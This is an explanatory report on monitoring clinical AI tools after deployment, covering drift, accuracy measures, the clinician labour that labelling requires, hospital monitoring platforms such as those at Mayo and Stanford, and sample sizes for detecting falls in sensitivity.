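# Monitoring clinical AI after deployment: the work of checking it, and when people can supply the right answers

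## Why does a clinical AI system need checking after it goes into use?

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from past medical data and uses them to help clinicians diagnose, treat or prioritise patients. An image reader examines scans. Aidoc's software, for example, marks head CT scans (cross-sectional X-ray images) that seem to show bleeding, so that a radiologist can look at those first. A risk score turns a patient's record into a number. The Epic Sepsis Model, which runs inside a hospital record system, estimates how likely an inpatient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A note-writing tool records a consultation and drafts an entry for the patient's file, and the doctor then corrects and signs the draft.

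Before a clinical AI system goes into use, its developer or the hospital normally validates it by running it on past cases with known answers and counting how often it is right. The result describes one set of patients, at one place and time. Performance monitoring starts after deployment and repeatedly measures how well the system does on current patients. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) explains that the environment around a model changes, so a good validation result does not guarantee later performance, and a hospital may have to retrain, recalibrate or withdraw the model. Developers test most AI devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, and according to the *Request For Public Comment* (2025) from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices in the US, such tests are not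 designed to predict behaviour in a changing clinic. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four deployed systems at one healthcare organisation and found that none kept performing at its validation level.

There is still little experience with monitoring clinical AI. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched the literature up to February 2026 for empirical work on clinical AI after the development stage and found 18 qualifying studies. The direct evidence from live use was concentrated in rich countries and in radiology. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) also notes how few practical reports there are to learn from. It comes from the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group that has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice since 2019.

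### The basic measures, on one month of head scans

A hypothetical hospital uses a tool that flags possible bleeding on head CT. The hospital performs 2,000 of these scans a month, and 100 of them (5%) show a bleed. The tool flags 90 of those 100. It also flags 95 of the 1,900 scans that show no bleed.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 95 | 185 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 1,805 | 1,815 |
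| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

To fill in this table, somebody has to know which scans really showed a bleed. The answer recorded as correct for a case is its *label*. The accepted procedure for deciding that answer is the *reference standard*, which may be a biopsy, a laboratory test, a panel of experts or, quite often, one senior doctor's opinion. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) tested Aidoc's software on 2,153 emergency scans in Geneva. Its reference standard was the final report of the attending radiologist, who had not seen the software's result. If the radiologist overlooks a small bleed that the tool has caught, the label is wrong and the tool's correct flag goes into the table as a false alarm.

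*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the AI flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom the AI does not flag, here 1,805 of 1,900, or 95%. Real products perform at about this level. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Alexopoulos, Tan and colleagues, 2026) pooled the studies of FDA-approved head-bleed tools and found a sensitivity of 90.7% and a specificity of 95.8%.

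A radiologist who receives the alarms will care more about the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition. In the example it is 90 of 185, or 49%. About half the alarms are false, even though the tool is right on 95% of the bleed-free scans, because there are 19 such scans for every bleed. PPV depends heavily on how common the condition is. In Geneva, 15.4% of the scans showed a bleed, and the PPV was 73% although the software's sensitivity was only 84% (it missed 53 of 331 bleeds). Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor guide when a condition is rare. The tool in the table is right on 1,895 of 2,000 scans, or 94.75%, while a tool that never flagged anything would be right on 95%.

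Most systems produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a flag. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the scores before anyone applies a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A system with a high AUROC can still produce too many alarms to be usable. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 31,951 hospital stays, using each patient's highest score before any sepsis began. The AUROC was high, at 0.86, but the PPV was 14.5%, or roughly one true case in seven flagged patients. Counting every prediction as a separate test lowered the AUROC to 0.62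 and the PPV to 4%.

*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives 200 patients a risk of 10% each, about 20 of them should turn out to have the condition. Calibration can worsen while the ranking of patients stays the same. For example, halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model makes the predictions too low but leaves the order of the patients, and hence the AUROC, unchanged.

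### How performance changes

These figures depend on where and how the software was tested, as well as on the software itself. Pedrini and colleagues compared their results with five earlier studies of the same product, and sensitivity across the six ranged from 68.2% to 92.3%. Patients, methods and the frequency of bleeding all differed between the hospitals. They can also change from year to year within one hospital. This is usually called *drift*, meaning a change over time in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them that can make a model less accurate. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) calls the model's inputs X and the outcome it is meant to predict Y. The distribution of X, the distribution of Y or the probability of Y given X can change, and in a hospital the causes are mostly ordinary.

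One reason to keep checking a clinical AI system is that its patients can change. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model as COVID-19 arrived. From three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to three weeks after, the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total daily alerts rose by 43% even though the number of inpatients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and the extra alerts may well have been correct.

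The head-CT table shows how a change in patients can matter even when the tool reads each kind of scan as well as before. Suppose the hospital starts scanning many more people after minor falls, and bleeds drop from 5% of scans to 2%. Out of 2,000 scans, 40 now show a bleed. The tool finds 36 of them and raises 98 false alarms, so the PPV falls from 49% to 27%. Sensitivity can change too, because some bleeds are harder to see. In Geneva the software caught 97.7% of cases that combined several types of bleeding but only 58.5% of subdural bleeds, which collect beneath the brain's outer covering. It caught two of the eight chronic subdural bleeds. Eight cases is a small sample, but a hospital that began to see more old, faint subdural bleeds could expect lower sensitivity from the same software.

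Equipment can also affect how a clinical AI performs. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer* tested a commercial AI on 55,916 screening examinations from one Scottish region, taken on five X-ray units of the same make and model. The AUROC was 0.95, but at the vendor's preset threshold the AI would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, while the screening service recalled 5.0%. The vendor then supplied a local threshold, but with it the AI's recall rate rose suddenly on several units, at a different date on each. Data stored with the images showed that these rises coincided with an upgrade of the X-ray units' software. Monthly recall rates were between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% after it, although the AI had not changed and the first human reader's recall rate had barely moved. Using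 separate thresholds for the two software versions reduced the AI's overall recall rate to 13.0%.

New equipment can also make an AI flag too few cases, which is more dangerous and easier to overlook than flagging too many. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied one AI at one threshold to 22,673 Swiss mammograms. The AI flagged 23.5% of the images from a Siemens device and 5.0% of those from a Philips device. Of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, it failed to flag 12 of 33 on the Philips device and 2 of 62 on the Siemens device. If a clinic replaced one device with the other, its AI would perform differently from that day on.

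A threshold can become outdated, as happened with Google's mammography system in London. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, set the threshold on data from 2016 and ran the system silently at two screening services in 2023. The AI would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold. The AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and new data, so anyone tracking only that measure would have missed the problem.

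Changes in how hospitals order tests and document care can affect models that work from patient records, much as a change of scanner can affect imaging models. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) built a model to predict death in hospital within two weeks from the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, a change in the number of orders for two common blood tests shifted the model's inputs, and its AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. A switch to a more sensitive version of a third blood test at two other hospitals produced no detectable shift, so a laboratory change is a reason to check the model but doesn't by itself show that the inputs have shifted.

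The relation between signs and disease can also change, so that the same findings mean something different. Feng and colleagues imagine a tool that warns of low blood pressure partly from a patient's medication history. If the hospital adopted new treatment guidelines, the same history would lead to a different blood pressure an hour later. An actual example is the 4C Mortality Score, a simple points score, hardly AI in the modern sense, that estimates a COVID-19 patient's risk of dying. Valderrama-Beltrán, Cuervo-Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of CURB-65, CRB-65, NEWS2, qSOFA, and 4C scores for predicting mortality*, checked it on 7,973 patients at seven Colombian hospitals. After doctors began to give steroids routinely in July 2020, the score overestimated deaths, especially among patients it rated as high-risk. It still ranked patients about as well as before, but its calibration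 had worsened. Much else changed during those months, so steroids may not be the whole explanation.

### Monitoring with labels and without

Andersen and colleagues divide monitoring methods into direct and indirect. Direct monitoring compares the AI's outputs with labels and produces the measures described above. Indirect monitoring needs no labels and tracks what the computer system records anyway, such as the make-up of the incoming data or the share of cases the AI flags. Of the 39 publications in their review, 21 described only direct methods, 5 only indirect methods, and 11 both.

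Monitoring without labels is quick and inexpensive, and for some kinds of drift it is enough to show that something has changed. The jump in recalls after the Scottish software upgrade was visible from the recall rate alone, before anyone checked which women had cancer. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* argues for monitoring the inputs when real-time labelling is too expensive, and adds that performance figures are a poor detector of changes in the data. But detecting a change is not enough to show that the AI has become worse. Andersen and colleagues call the link between indirect signals and true performance highly unpredictable. For example, sepsis alerts doubled as a share of patients during COVID-19, and nobody could tell from the count whether the model was failing or the patients were sicker.

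The opposite error is worse. If the head-CT tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 70%, it would flag 70 bleeds a month instead of 90. With the same 95 false alarms, its monthly total would fall from 185 flags to 165. Chance alone moves a count of that size by a dozen or so either way, so the drop would hardly stand out, yet missed bleeds would have risen from 10 a month to 30. To find them, somebody would have to check the 1,835 scans that the tool did not flag. A change in how signs relate to disease is even harder to catch without labels, because the incoming data can look normal. Valderrama-Beltrán and colleagues could show that the 4C score had gone wrong only because they knew which patients were alive after 30 days, and for those who had gone home, this meant checking a government register.

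The correct answers needed to check an AI system, known as labels, often have to come from busy people. Andersen and colleagues name ethical concerns, scarce resources and delay as the reasons why hospitals lack them. Labels seem easier to get for head CT, as long as a radiologist still reads every scan and writes a report. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers a service in which the AI signs off normal chest images alone. Hospitals could then no longer use the usual audits, which look for discrepancies between reports, and radiologists might have to report a random selection of the "normal" images to check the AI. A note-writing tool has no second report, so the doctor who was in the room has to compare the draft with what the patient said, even though the tool was supposed to save that doctor time. Regulators urge hospitals to monitor, whoever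 turns out to be legally responsible, but Andersen and colleagues found that official sources offer little or no guidance on which methods to use. Each hospital has to decide for itself how much of its radiologists' time to spend on labels.

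## What work does monitoring ask of clinicians and hospitals?

Producing labels is only part of the work. Somebody also has to keep the data flowing, look at the results and find out what happened when a figure changes. The *validation burden* is all the time, money and attention that people spend on producing labels and acting on monitoring results. For a hospital that monitors its own AI, the main tasks are these:

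| Task | Who usually does it | What makes the work grow |
|---|---|---|
| Answering feedback prompts during care | The clinician using the AI | Number of prompts |
| Re-reading images | Radiologists | Number of images checked |
| Reviewing patient charts or AI-written notes | Doctors and nurses | Number of charts checked |
| Settling disagreements about the correct answer | Another clinician, often a senior one | Number of disputed cases |
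| Investigating alarms | Data scientists and IT staff, with a clinician's help | Number of alarms |
| Maintaining data feeds and dashboards | IT staff and data scientists | Number of models, and of changes to the hospital's systems |

Prompts, re-reading, chart review and disagreements cost something for every case checked. Data feeds and dashboards are mostly a fixed cost, which the hospital pays whether it checks ten cases or a thousand. An alarm costs whatever it takes to investigate, even if the AI turns out to be working properly. (An alarm here is a warning about the AI, such as a sudden drop in the number of scans it flags.) A year's burden is therefore roughly

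fixed work + (labels × time per label) + (alarms × time per investigation).

No single profession can do all the work of monitoring. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations that make three people jointly responsible for each model: a clinical lead who knows the care it affects, a data scientist who can interpret its performance and an IT professional who runs the infrastructure.

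### The cost of a label

To test Hyperscribe, a note-writing tool made by the US company Canvas Medical, 20 clinicians built 823 test cases, most of them from real visits (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*). For each case, a clinician read the transcript of the visit and the patient's history, compared three to five versions of the note, picked the best and the worst, and wrote down the criteria a good note should meet. A second clinician then did the same independently. The clinicians reported a median of 18 minutes per case, with a range of 5 to 30. Long mental-health conversations and cancer visits with complicated treatment plans took longer. Half of the clinicians who answered a survey said they became faster with practice.

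The whole effort took 919 hours over five months, an average of 67 minutes for each of the 823 cases. That is far more than the median of 18 minutes, partly because two clinicians worked on every case and the total includes their training. A hospital that budgeted from the median alone would run out of clinician time early. Shah and colleagues put the cost at about $29.50 for each set of criteria that a clinician wrote and $0.02 for each set that a language model wrote. The clinicians' figure implies a wage of about $100 an hour. At that wage, 919 hours would cost about $92,000. All the computing for the project cost about $25,000. Several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical, but they had little reason to exaggerate how much labour their method needs.

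A set of written criteria is more detailed than the yes-or-no label that a head scan needs. Canvas Medical can reuse its criteria to score each new version of its software on the same 823 cases. But a hospital that wants to know how the tool did last month has to check last month's notes, and each one needs a new judgement. If a review took 18 minutes, checking 100 notes a month would take 30 hours. A second reviewer would double that to 60 hours. If the two disagreed on 20 notes, it would take a third person another six hours to settle them.

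Having experts re-read images is also expensive, according to *A Multisite, Report-Based, Centralized Infrastructure for Feedback and Monitoring of Radiology AI/ML* (2020), by Benjamin, Engelhard and colleagues at the equipment maker Philips. The paper warns that radiologists won't use tools that slow them down. In the head-CT example, re-reading one month's 1,835 unflagged scans to find the 10 missed bleeds would take 153 hours at five minutes per scan, nearly a month of full-time work for one radiologist. In practice the hospital would check a sample, and the sample size would depend on how precise the estimate has to be.

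### Why feedback buttons bring in so few answers

Clinicians rarely click feedback buttons that could reduce this work, even though they have just read the AI's output, know the patient and need only a second to choose thumbs up or down. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that answers questions about patients inside the record system of an academic medical centre. Between September 2025 and April 2026, users rated 1,196 of its 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. After the researchers removed follow-up questions, incomplete entries and staff tests of the system, 878 ratings remained.

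Written comments are even rarer. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 50,123 visits at a large US hospital system in which doctors used a note-writing tool. Doctors commented on 467 of the notes (0.93%). Only 55 of the 470 doctors ever wrote a comment, and one of them wrote 151, almost a third of the total.

A doctor who finds a wrong dose in a draft has to correct it for the patient's sake, but reporting the error afterward takes extra time and does nothing for that patient. This is probably one reason errors go unreported, and Dai and colleagues warn that a lack of comments does not imply a lack of safety concerns. Some errors also go unreported because nobody notices them. If a summary leaves out an old diagnosis, a reader who doesn't know about the diagnosis won't notice that it's missing.

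Clinicians do give feedback when they have agreed to take part in a study that asks for it. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, a 2026 study of an AI for genetic analysis, recorded 96 feedback submissions for 111 conversations (86.5%). The participants had a set procedure to follow and few conversations each, commonly around ten. In a hospital's record system, by contrast, nobody has to use the feedback button, and a busy user may see it many times a day.

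A small sample can still be informative if it resembles the whole, but voluntary feedback usually doesn't. In the hospital that Unell and colleagues studied, residents (doctors in training) used the system often but rarely rated it, while nurses rated it much more. Physicians also rejected more answers than average, and nurses fewer. In the cardiology department, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated, and nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. The physicians who gave reasons complained of false information and missing clinical detail. The nurse practitioners may have asked easier questions or needed only a broad summary for their work.

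These differences can make the AI seem to change when it hasn't. Together, the cardiology users rejected 10 of the 50 answers they rated, or 20%. If physicians and nurse practitioners had rated equal numbers of answers, and each group's rejection rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been 46%. A campaign to get physicians to use the button more could therefore more than double the apparent failure rate.

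Most users gave no rating, which creates an even larger uncertainty. In the last 19 weeks of the study, users rejected 168 of the 427 rated answers that the researchers analysed, or 39%. If the users who gave no rating were as critical as those who did, about two in five of all answers were unsatisfactory, but if they were all content, the share was below 1%. The ratings alone can't show which estimate is closer to the truth. They are also imperfect labels of correctness, since a user may reject a correct answer for its style or length, or accept a wrong one without noticing.

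Comments are more useful for learning what kinds of error occur. The doctors in Dai and colleagues' study reported misspelt drug names, wrong doses and diagnoses that the patient didn't have. Medication errors made up 18.5% of the comments left after the researchers removed those unrelated to safety, but that percentage is a poor measure of how often such errors happen. Missing details in sleep medicine, for instance, made up 17.2%, apparently because one sleep specialist commented a great deal.

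Somebody also has to deal with each comment. Users of Hyperscribe sent 107 over about three months in 2025, and Canvas Medical linked every one to an internal investigation record. Some complaints led to changes in the software. Others came from users who had misunderstood how it was meant to work, and the company had to explain it. The share of comments reporting errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that the repairs worked, but they acknowledge that the comments came from early adopters and may overrepresent the most engaged users.

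### Data feeds and alarms at the Mayo Clinic

Much of the remaining work goes into the computer systems around the model. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes this work for Control Tower, a model at the Mayo Clinic that predicts which inpatients need palliative care (care meant to relieve the suffering of seriously ill people). Mayo introduced the model in 2018, and it covers all inpatients at two hospitals in Rochester, Minnesota. It uses 126 inputs, such as laboratory values and previous diagnoses, and produces about 80,000 predictions a day.

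The team took six months to build a monitoring platform. Its opening screen shows the spread of risk scores on each of the past 14 days and compares the past two weeks with the model's training data. Other screens show the same comparison for every input, the share of missing values and the daily number of predictions. Four team members took month-long turns checking the platform every Monday and Thursday. The Monday check caught problems from the weekend, and the Thursday check left time for repairs before the next weekend. The person who had built the model stayed off the rota to be free to retrain it if necessary.

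A check took 5 to 10 minutes when nothing was wrong, so the routine work came to 10 to 20 minutes a week. At that rate, checking the screens for Mayo's 17 radiology algorithms would take about three to six hours a week. That is little time compared with the 30 hours needed to review 100 notes once, but it excludes the six months of building and any time spent on problems.

Faust and colleagues list 14 examples of the many problems that arose from August 2019 to May 2023, nearly all ordinary computer faults. A server restarted without warning, a security certificate expired, and an upgrade of the record system caused errors in the model. In November 2022 a change to the database of diagnosis codes broke one of the model's queries. The team could usually fix such faults within a day with help from the hospital's IT staff. When the hospital put IT staff on leave during the pandemic, repairs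 took up to a week and the model was unavailable for longer.

In one case, the platform showed a gradual fall in troponin tests, which detect heart damage. Doctors were still ordering the tests, but the laboratory had adopted a new code for them, and the model, which had never seen the code, was treating the results as absent. The team fixed this by linking the new code to the old input, without retraining the model. But to find the cause, somebody had to notice a statistical trend and then learn how the laboratory recorded its tests. Faust and colleagues argue that a hospital can't simply hand such work to an IT department, because there is no fixed signal to alert staff who lack clinical or statistical knowledge that something is wrong.

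The platform could also raise false alarms. It coloured an input red when a statistical test found a change at the 5% significance level. With 126 inputs, about six would turn red by chance even if nothing had changed. The team therefore ranked the inputs by their importance to the model, so that a change in a minor one could wait. Team members still disagreed about how much change mattered. One might ignore a 5% shift that another wanted to act on at once, and they settled such questions by email. A false alarm takes longer to deal with the further somebody has to trace it before ruling out a fault.

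Clinicians did less in this arrangement. They received colour-coded messages about the model's status, and a red message meant they should not use the model until the team had fixed the problem. Other proposals would give them more work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes that senior clinicians and safety teams review alert rates, error patterns and incident reports every week or month, and again after any incident or software update. They would also have to decide whether a change was random variation or real drift.

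Despite all this work, the Mayo platform could not show whether Control Tower was still accurate, because it lacked a data feed recording which patients actually received palliative care. The team had intended to build one, but other projects took priority, so the platform tracked the predicted risks instead. The average predicted risk rose by 0.005% a day, which the team considered too small to matter. In July 2023 the platform was still in use after two years, and the team was preparing automatic email warnings so that people could check it less often.

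Other hospitals have also found it easier to record how a tool is used than whether its answers are right. Duke University's health system runs Scout, a language model that searches and summarises patient records. The system logs the user, patient record, response and citations for every task. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) uses such logs to study who adopted the tool and how, but does not include a new test of its performance. The system creates these logs automatically, but a person who knows the patient record still has to judge whether each answer was right.

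### Stanford Health Care's framework

At Stanford Health Care, every plan for monitoring an AI system has to specify in advance which measures to collect, when to review them, who is responsible for acting on a change and what that person should do. The possible decisions include updating the system and withdrawing it. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes this framework, which covers both traditional models and generative AI, meaning systems that write text or produce other content.

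The framework divides monitoring into system integrity, performance and impact. *System integrity* covers whether the software is running, whether it produces errors and whether changes to other hospital systems have disrupted it. Most of the faults in Mayo's log would belong here. *Performance* covers whether the AI stays accurate as medical practice and incoming data change. *Impact* covers whether the system still benefits clinicians and patients.

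For the head-CT tool, each part of monitoring requires different work. To check integrity, IT staff could compare the number of scans taken with the number the tool analysed, and they could automate most of this. To check performance, radiologists would have to supply labels. To check impact, the hospital might measure whether patients with bleeds now get treatment sooner, which would require treatment times and a fair comparison with the period before the tool arrived. A tool can pass one check and fail another. For example, if radiologists already read every emergency scan within minutes, an accurate tool that runs without faults may save no time.

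Stanford has deployed a model that predicts which laboratory tests are of low value. The software vendor Censinet reports that the hospital tracks how often clinicians accept or override the model's alerts and collects their comments. An acceptance rate takes no extra work to collect, because the record system stores each click. But it has the same weakness as a thumbs-up, because a clinician can accept bad advice or override good advice.

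*DEPLOYR* (2023) describes software that Stanford researchers built to run their own models inside the hospital's record system and track their performance over time. They tested it with twelve models that ran silently, so clinicians' clicks triggered predictions that had no effect on care. Sharing such software across many models can reduce the setup work for each one, but each model still needs its own labels and someone to interpret them.

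Keyes and colleagues name effort and cost as obstacles for health systems with limited resources. Departments in a large organisation may also have different priorities and disagree about what counts as success. Vanderbilt University met a related difficulty when it designed dashboards for its own monitoring system. The dashboards had to support teams spread across the health system as they followed up signs that an algorithm had deteriorated (*Human Centered Design of an Artificial Intelligence Monitoring System*, 2025).

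### How many hospitals do the work

Stanford and Mayo are unusually well equipped, and many hospitals do much less. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1% monitored their AI after implementation in 2024, though most of those lacked continuous drift detection. It also reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not evaluate accuracy after deployment.

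A hospital that says it monitors its AI may be doing very little. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports interviews in which most institutions had no fixed method. A chief medical informatics officer at a major US academic centre recalled that nobody there monitored anything about five years earlier, and that the centre began by asking for a yearly check. A physician at another large centre described deploying a tool, checking its performance at some later point and comparing the result with the published figures.

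Many hospitals also start using AI before they have planned how to monitor it. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* scored two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service against a readiness checklist. When the systems went live, procurement and data protection were more complete than local validation and the rules for monitoring or stopping the AI. Two deployments are too few to represent the health service, but the pattern is plausible, because hospitals need a contract to buy software and can easily start using it without a monitoring plan. Manufacturers often don't supply a plan either. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found a monitoring plan for only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools.

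Most AI systems deployed in radiology, where clinical AI is most common, lack robust performance monitoring, according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026). A shortage of money and staff is an obvious explanation. IHI considers most health systems neither staffed nor funded to monitor AI comprehensively. Hospitals also lack an agreed standard for how large a change should prompt action. The 25 reviews that El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues examined in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026) consistently recommended monitoring but shared no such standard.

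In November 2026, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reported on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None of the studies described a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch, though nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and early testing. The finding is hard to check because Yesil doesn't give the review's title or authors. It also doesn't support Yesil's opening claim that human oversight "vanishes" when software goes live, since a study may end at launch or leave out arrangements that the hospital did have.

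A hospital can monitor an AI regularly without giving clinicians a formal role. At Mayo, the model's development team checked the platform, and the palliative-care staff learned the result from a coloured message. This kind of check can catch an expired certificate, but it won't detect a wrong diagnosis in an AI-written note. The hospital will learn of that error only if a clinician notices it and takes the time to report it.

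## How many checked cases does a reliable estimate need?

A hospital can check a sample of its AI's cases, but it may learn very little from a small one. Suppose a radiologist re-reads 100 randomly chosen scans from the head-CT example. About five will show a bleed. Even if the tool flagged all five, its true sensitivity could be as low as 48%, because a tool with that sensitivity would still flag all five about one time in forty.

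### Measuring performance once

Sensitivity, specificity and PPV are all proportions, so the same formula gives the number of labels for each:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

The number of labelled cases needed is *n*, counting only patients with the condition for sensitivity, patients without it for specificity and flagged patients for PPV. The fraction *p* is the value the hospital expects, perhaps from earlier tests. The margin of error is *d*, so 0.05 means five percentage points either way. The number 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that if the hospital repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true value. The term p(1 − p) reflects how much the result varies by chance. It is largest when p is 0.5, so a hospital with no idea what to expect can safely use that value.

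Because the formula squares the margin, halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed. A margin of five points either way is a reasonable target. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) suggests a range no more than ten points wide.

For the head-CT tool, with an expected sensitivity of 90%, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025, or about 139 confirmed bleeds. Nobody knows in advance which scans show a bleed, so the hospital has to check enough random scans to find that many. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* (Malhotra and Indrayan, 2010) uses a version of the formula that divides by the prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. If 5% of scans show a bleed, the hospital needs to check about 2,770 scans.

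If a radiologist takes three minutes to check a scan for bleeding, checking that many scans takes 139 hours, or 231 hours at the five minutes assumed earlier for a re-read. At three minutes each, the hours equal the number of bleeds because the radiologist has to read 20 scans, an hour's work, to find each one. The hospital performs only 2,000 head scans a month, so even checking a full month's scans would leave a margin of error of about six percentage points.

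Measuring PPV takes much less work. The expected value is 49%, close to the 50% at which the formula requires the largest sample, so the hospital needs about 384 flagged scans. But it already knows which scans the tool flagged, so the radiologist can read only those. The reading takes 19 hours, though the tool takes about two months to flag that many scans.

The difference comes from how common errors are in each group. About half of the flagged scans are false alarms, so a radiologist finds one roughly every six minutes. The 10 missed bleeds are spread among 1,815 unflagged scans, about one in 180, so finding one takes nine hours on average. A hospital short of radiologists will be tempted to check only the flagged scans. It would then learn how often the tool raises a false alarm but not how often it misses a bleed.

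The formula is an approximation that gives numbers that are too low when a tool is almost always right. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a paper on testing cattle for tuberculosis, compares it with an exact method. For a sensitivity of 70% and a margin of five points, the formula gives 323 animals and the exact method gives 353. For a specificity of 99.85% and a margin of half a point, the formula gives 231 and the exact method gives 696. Even at 90%, the formula's result is slightly too low. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, which advises on tests for an enzyme deficiency, lists 158 cases for the same ten-point range, so 139 bleeds is best treated as a minimum.

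### Noticing that performance has fallen

A hospital that already has a good estimate of the tool's sensitivity may only want to know whether sensitivity has dropped. The usual approach is to assume that it hasn't changed and check whether the tool has missed more bleeds than chance would explain. Any such test risks raising a false alarm or missing a real drop. The chance of detecting a drop of a given size is the test's *power*.

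The statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a formula for this. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, it becomes:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

In the example, p₀ is the share of bleeds the tool usually misses, and p₁ is the higher share the hospital wants to be able to notice. The number 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false alarm in a one-sided test, which looks only for worsening, and 0.842 corresponds to 80% power.

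If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the share of missed bleeds rises from 10% to 20%. The formula gives a sample of 69 bleeds, which takes 1,380 random scans and 69 hours of reading to find. With 80% power, the hospital would still overlook one such fall in five. NIST's *Sample sizes required* uses the same rise in defective products on a factory line as an example and, with 90% power, gets 102. It also describes a correction for the formula's approximations, which would add 10 cases to either figure.

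Andersen and colleagues ask how many patients an AI has to misclassify before a hospital can detect a drop in performance. In this example it takes 12, because the hospital would expect about 7 misses among 69 bleeds and would see 12 or more by chance only 4% of the time. Beyond those in the checked sample, the tool will have missed other bleeds in scans that nobody re-read.

Smaller falls are much harder to detect, and confirming a fall from 90% to 85% takes 253 bleeds, or about 5,060 scans. The hospital also needs more bleeds if it chooses to disregard small falls. Dolin and colleagues propose fixing the largest acceptable drop in advance and testing whether the AI has exceeded it. If the hospital tolerates a drop of five points and sensitivity has fallen to 80%, it has to show that sensitivity is below 85%, which takes 342 bleeds. The tolerance avoids alarms about trivial changes, but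 here confirming a serious change takes five times as many bleeds as it would without one.

All these figures assume the hospital knows the old sensitivity exactly. If it has to measure sensitivity in both periods, detecting the fall from 90% to 80% takes about 157 bleeds from each, which in total is more than four times as many as when the old sensitivity is known.

### Rarer conditions and separate groups of patients

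The hospital needs the same number of bleeds however common they are, so the radiologist has to read more scans when bleeds are rare. If only 1% of scans showed a bleed, the radiologist would have to read 100 scans, on average, to find each one. The radiologist also has to read more scans if the hospital wants a separate estimate for each of several patient groups, because every group needs its own full set of bleeds. The table assumes four groups of equal size, with bleeds equally common in each.

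| Aim | Bleeds needed | If 5% of scans show a bleed | If 1% of scans show a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure sensitivity within 5 points | 139 | 2,770 scans, 139 hours | 13,800 scans, 690 hours |
| The same for each of four groups | 556 | 11,100 scans, 555 hours | 55,300 scans, 2,765 hours |
| Notice a fall from 90% to 80% | 69 | 1,380 scans, 69 hours | 6,900 scans, 345 hours |
| The same for each of four groups | 276 | 5,520 scans, 276 hours | 27,600 scans, 1,380 hours |

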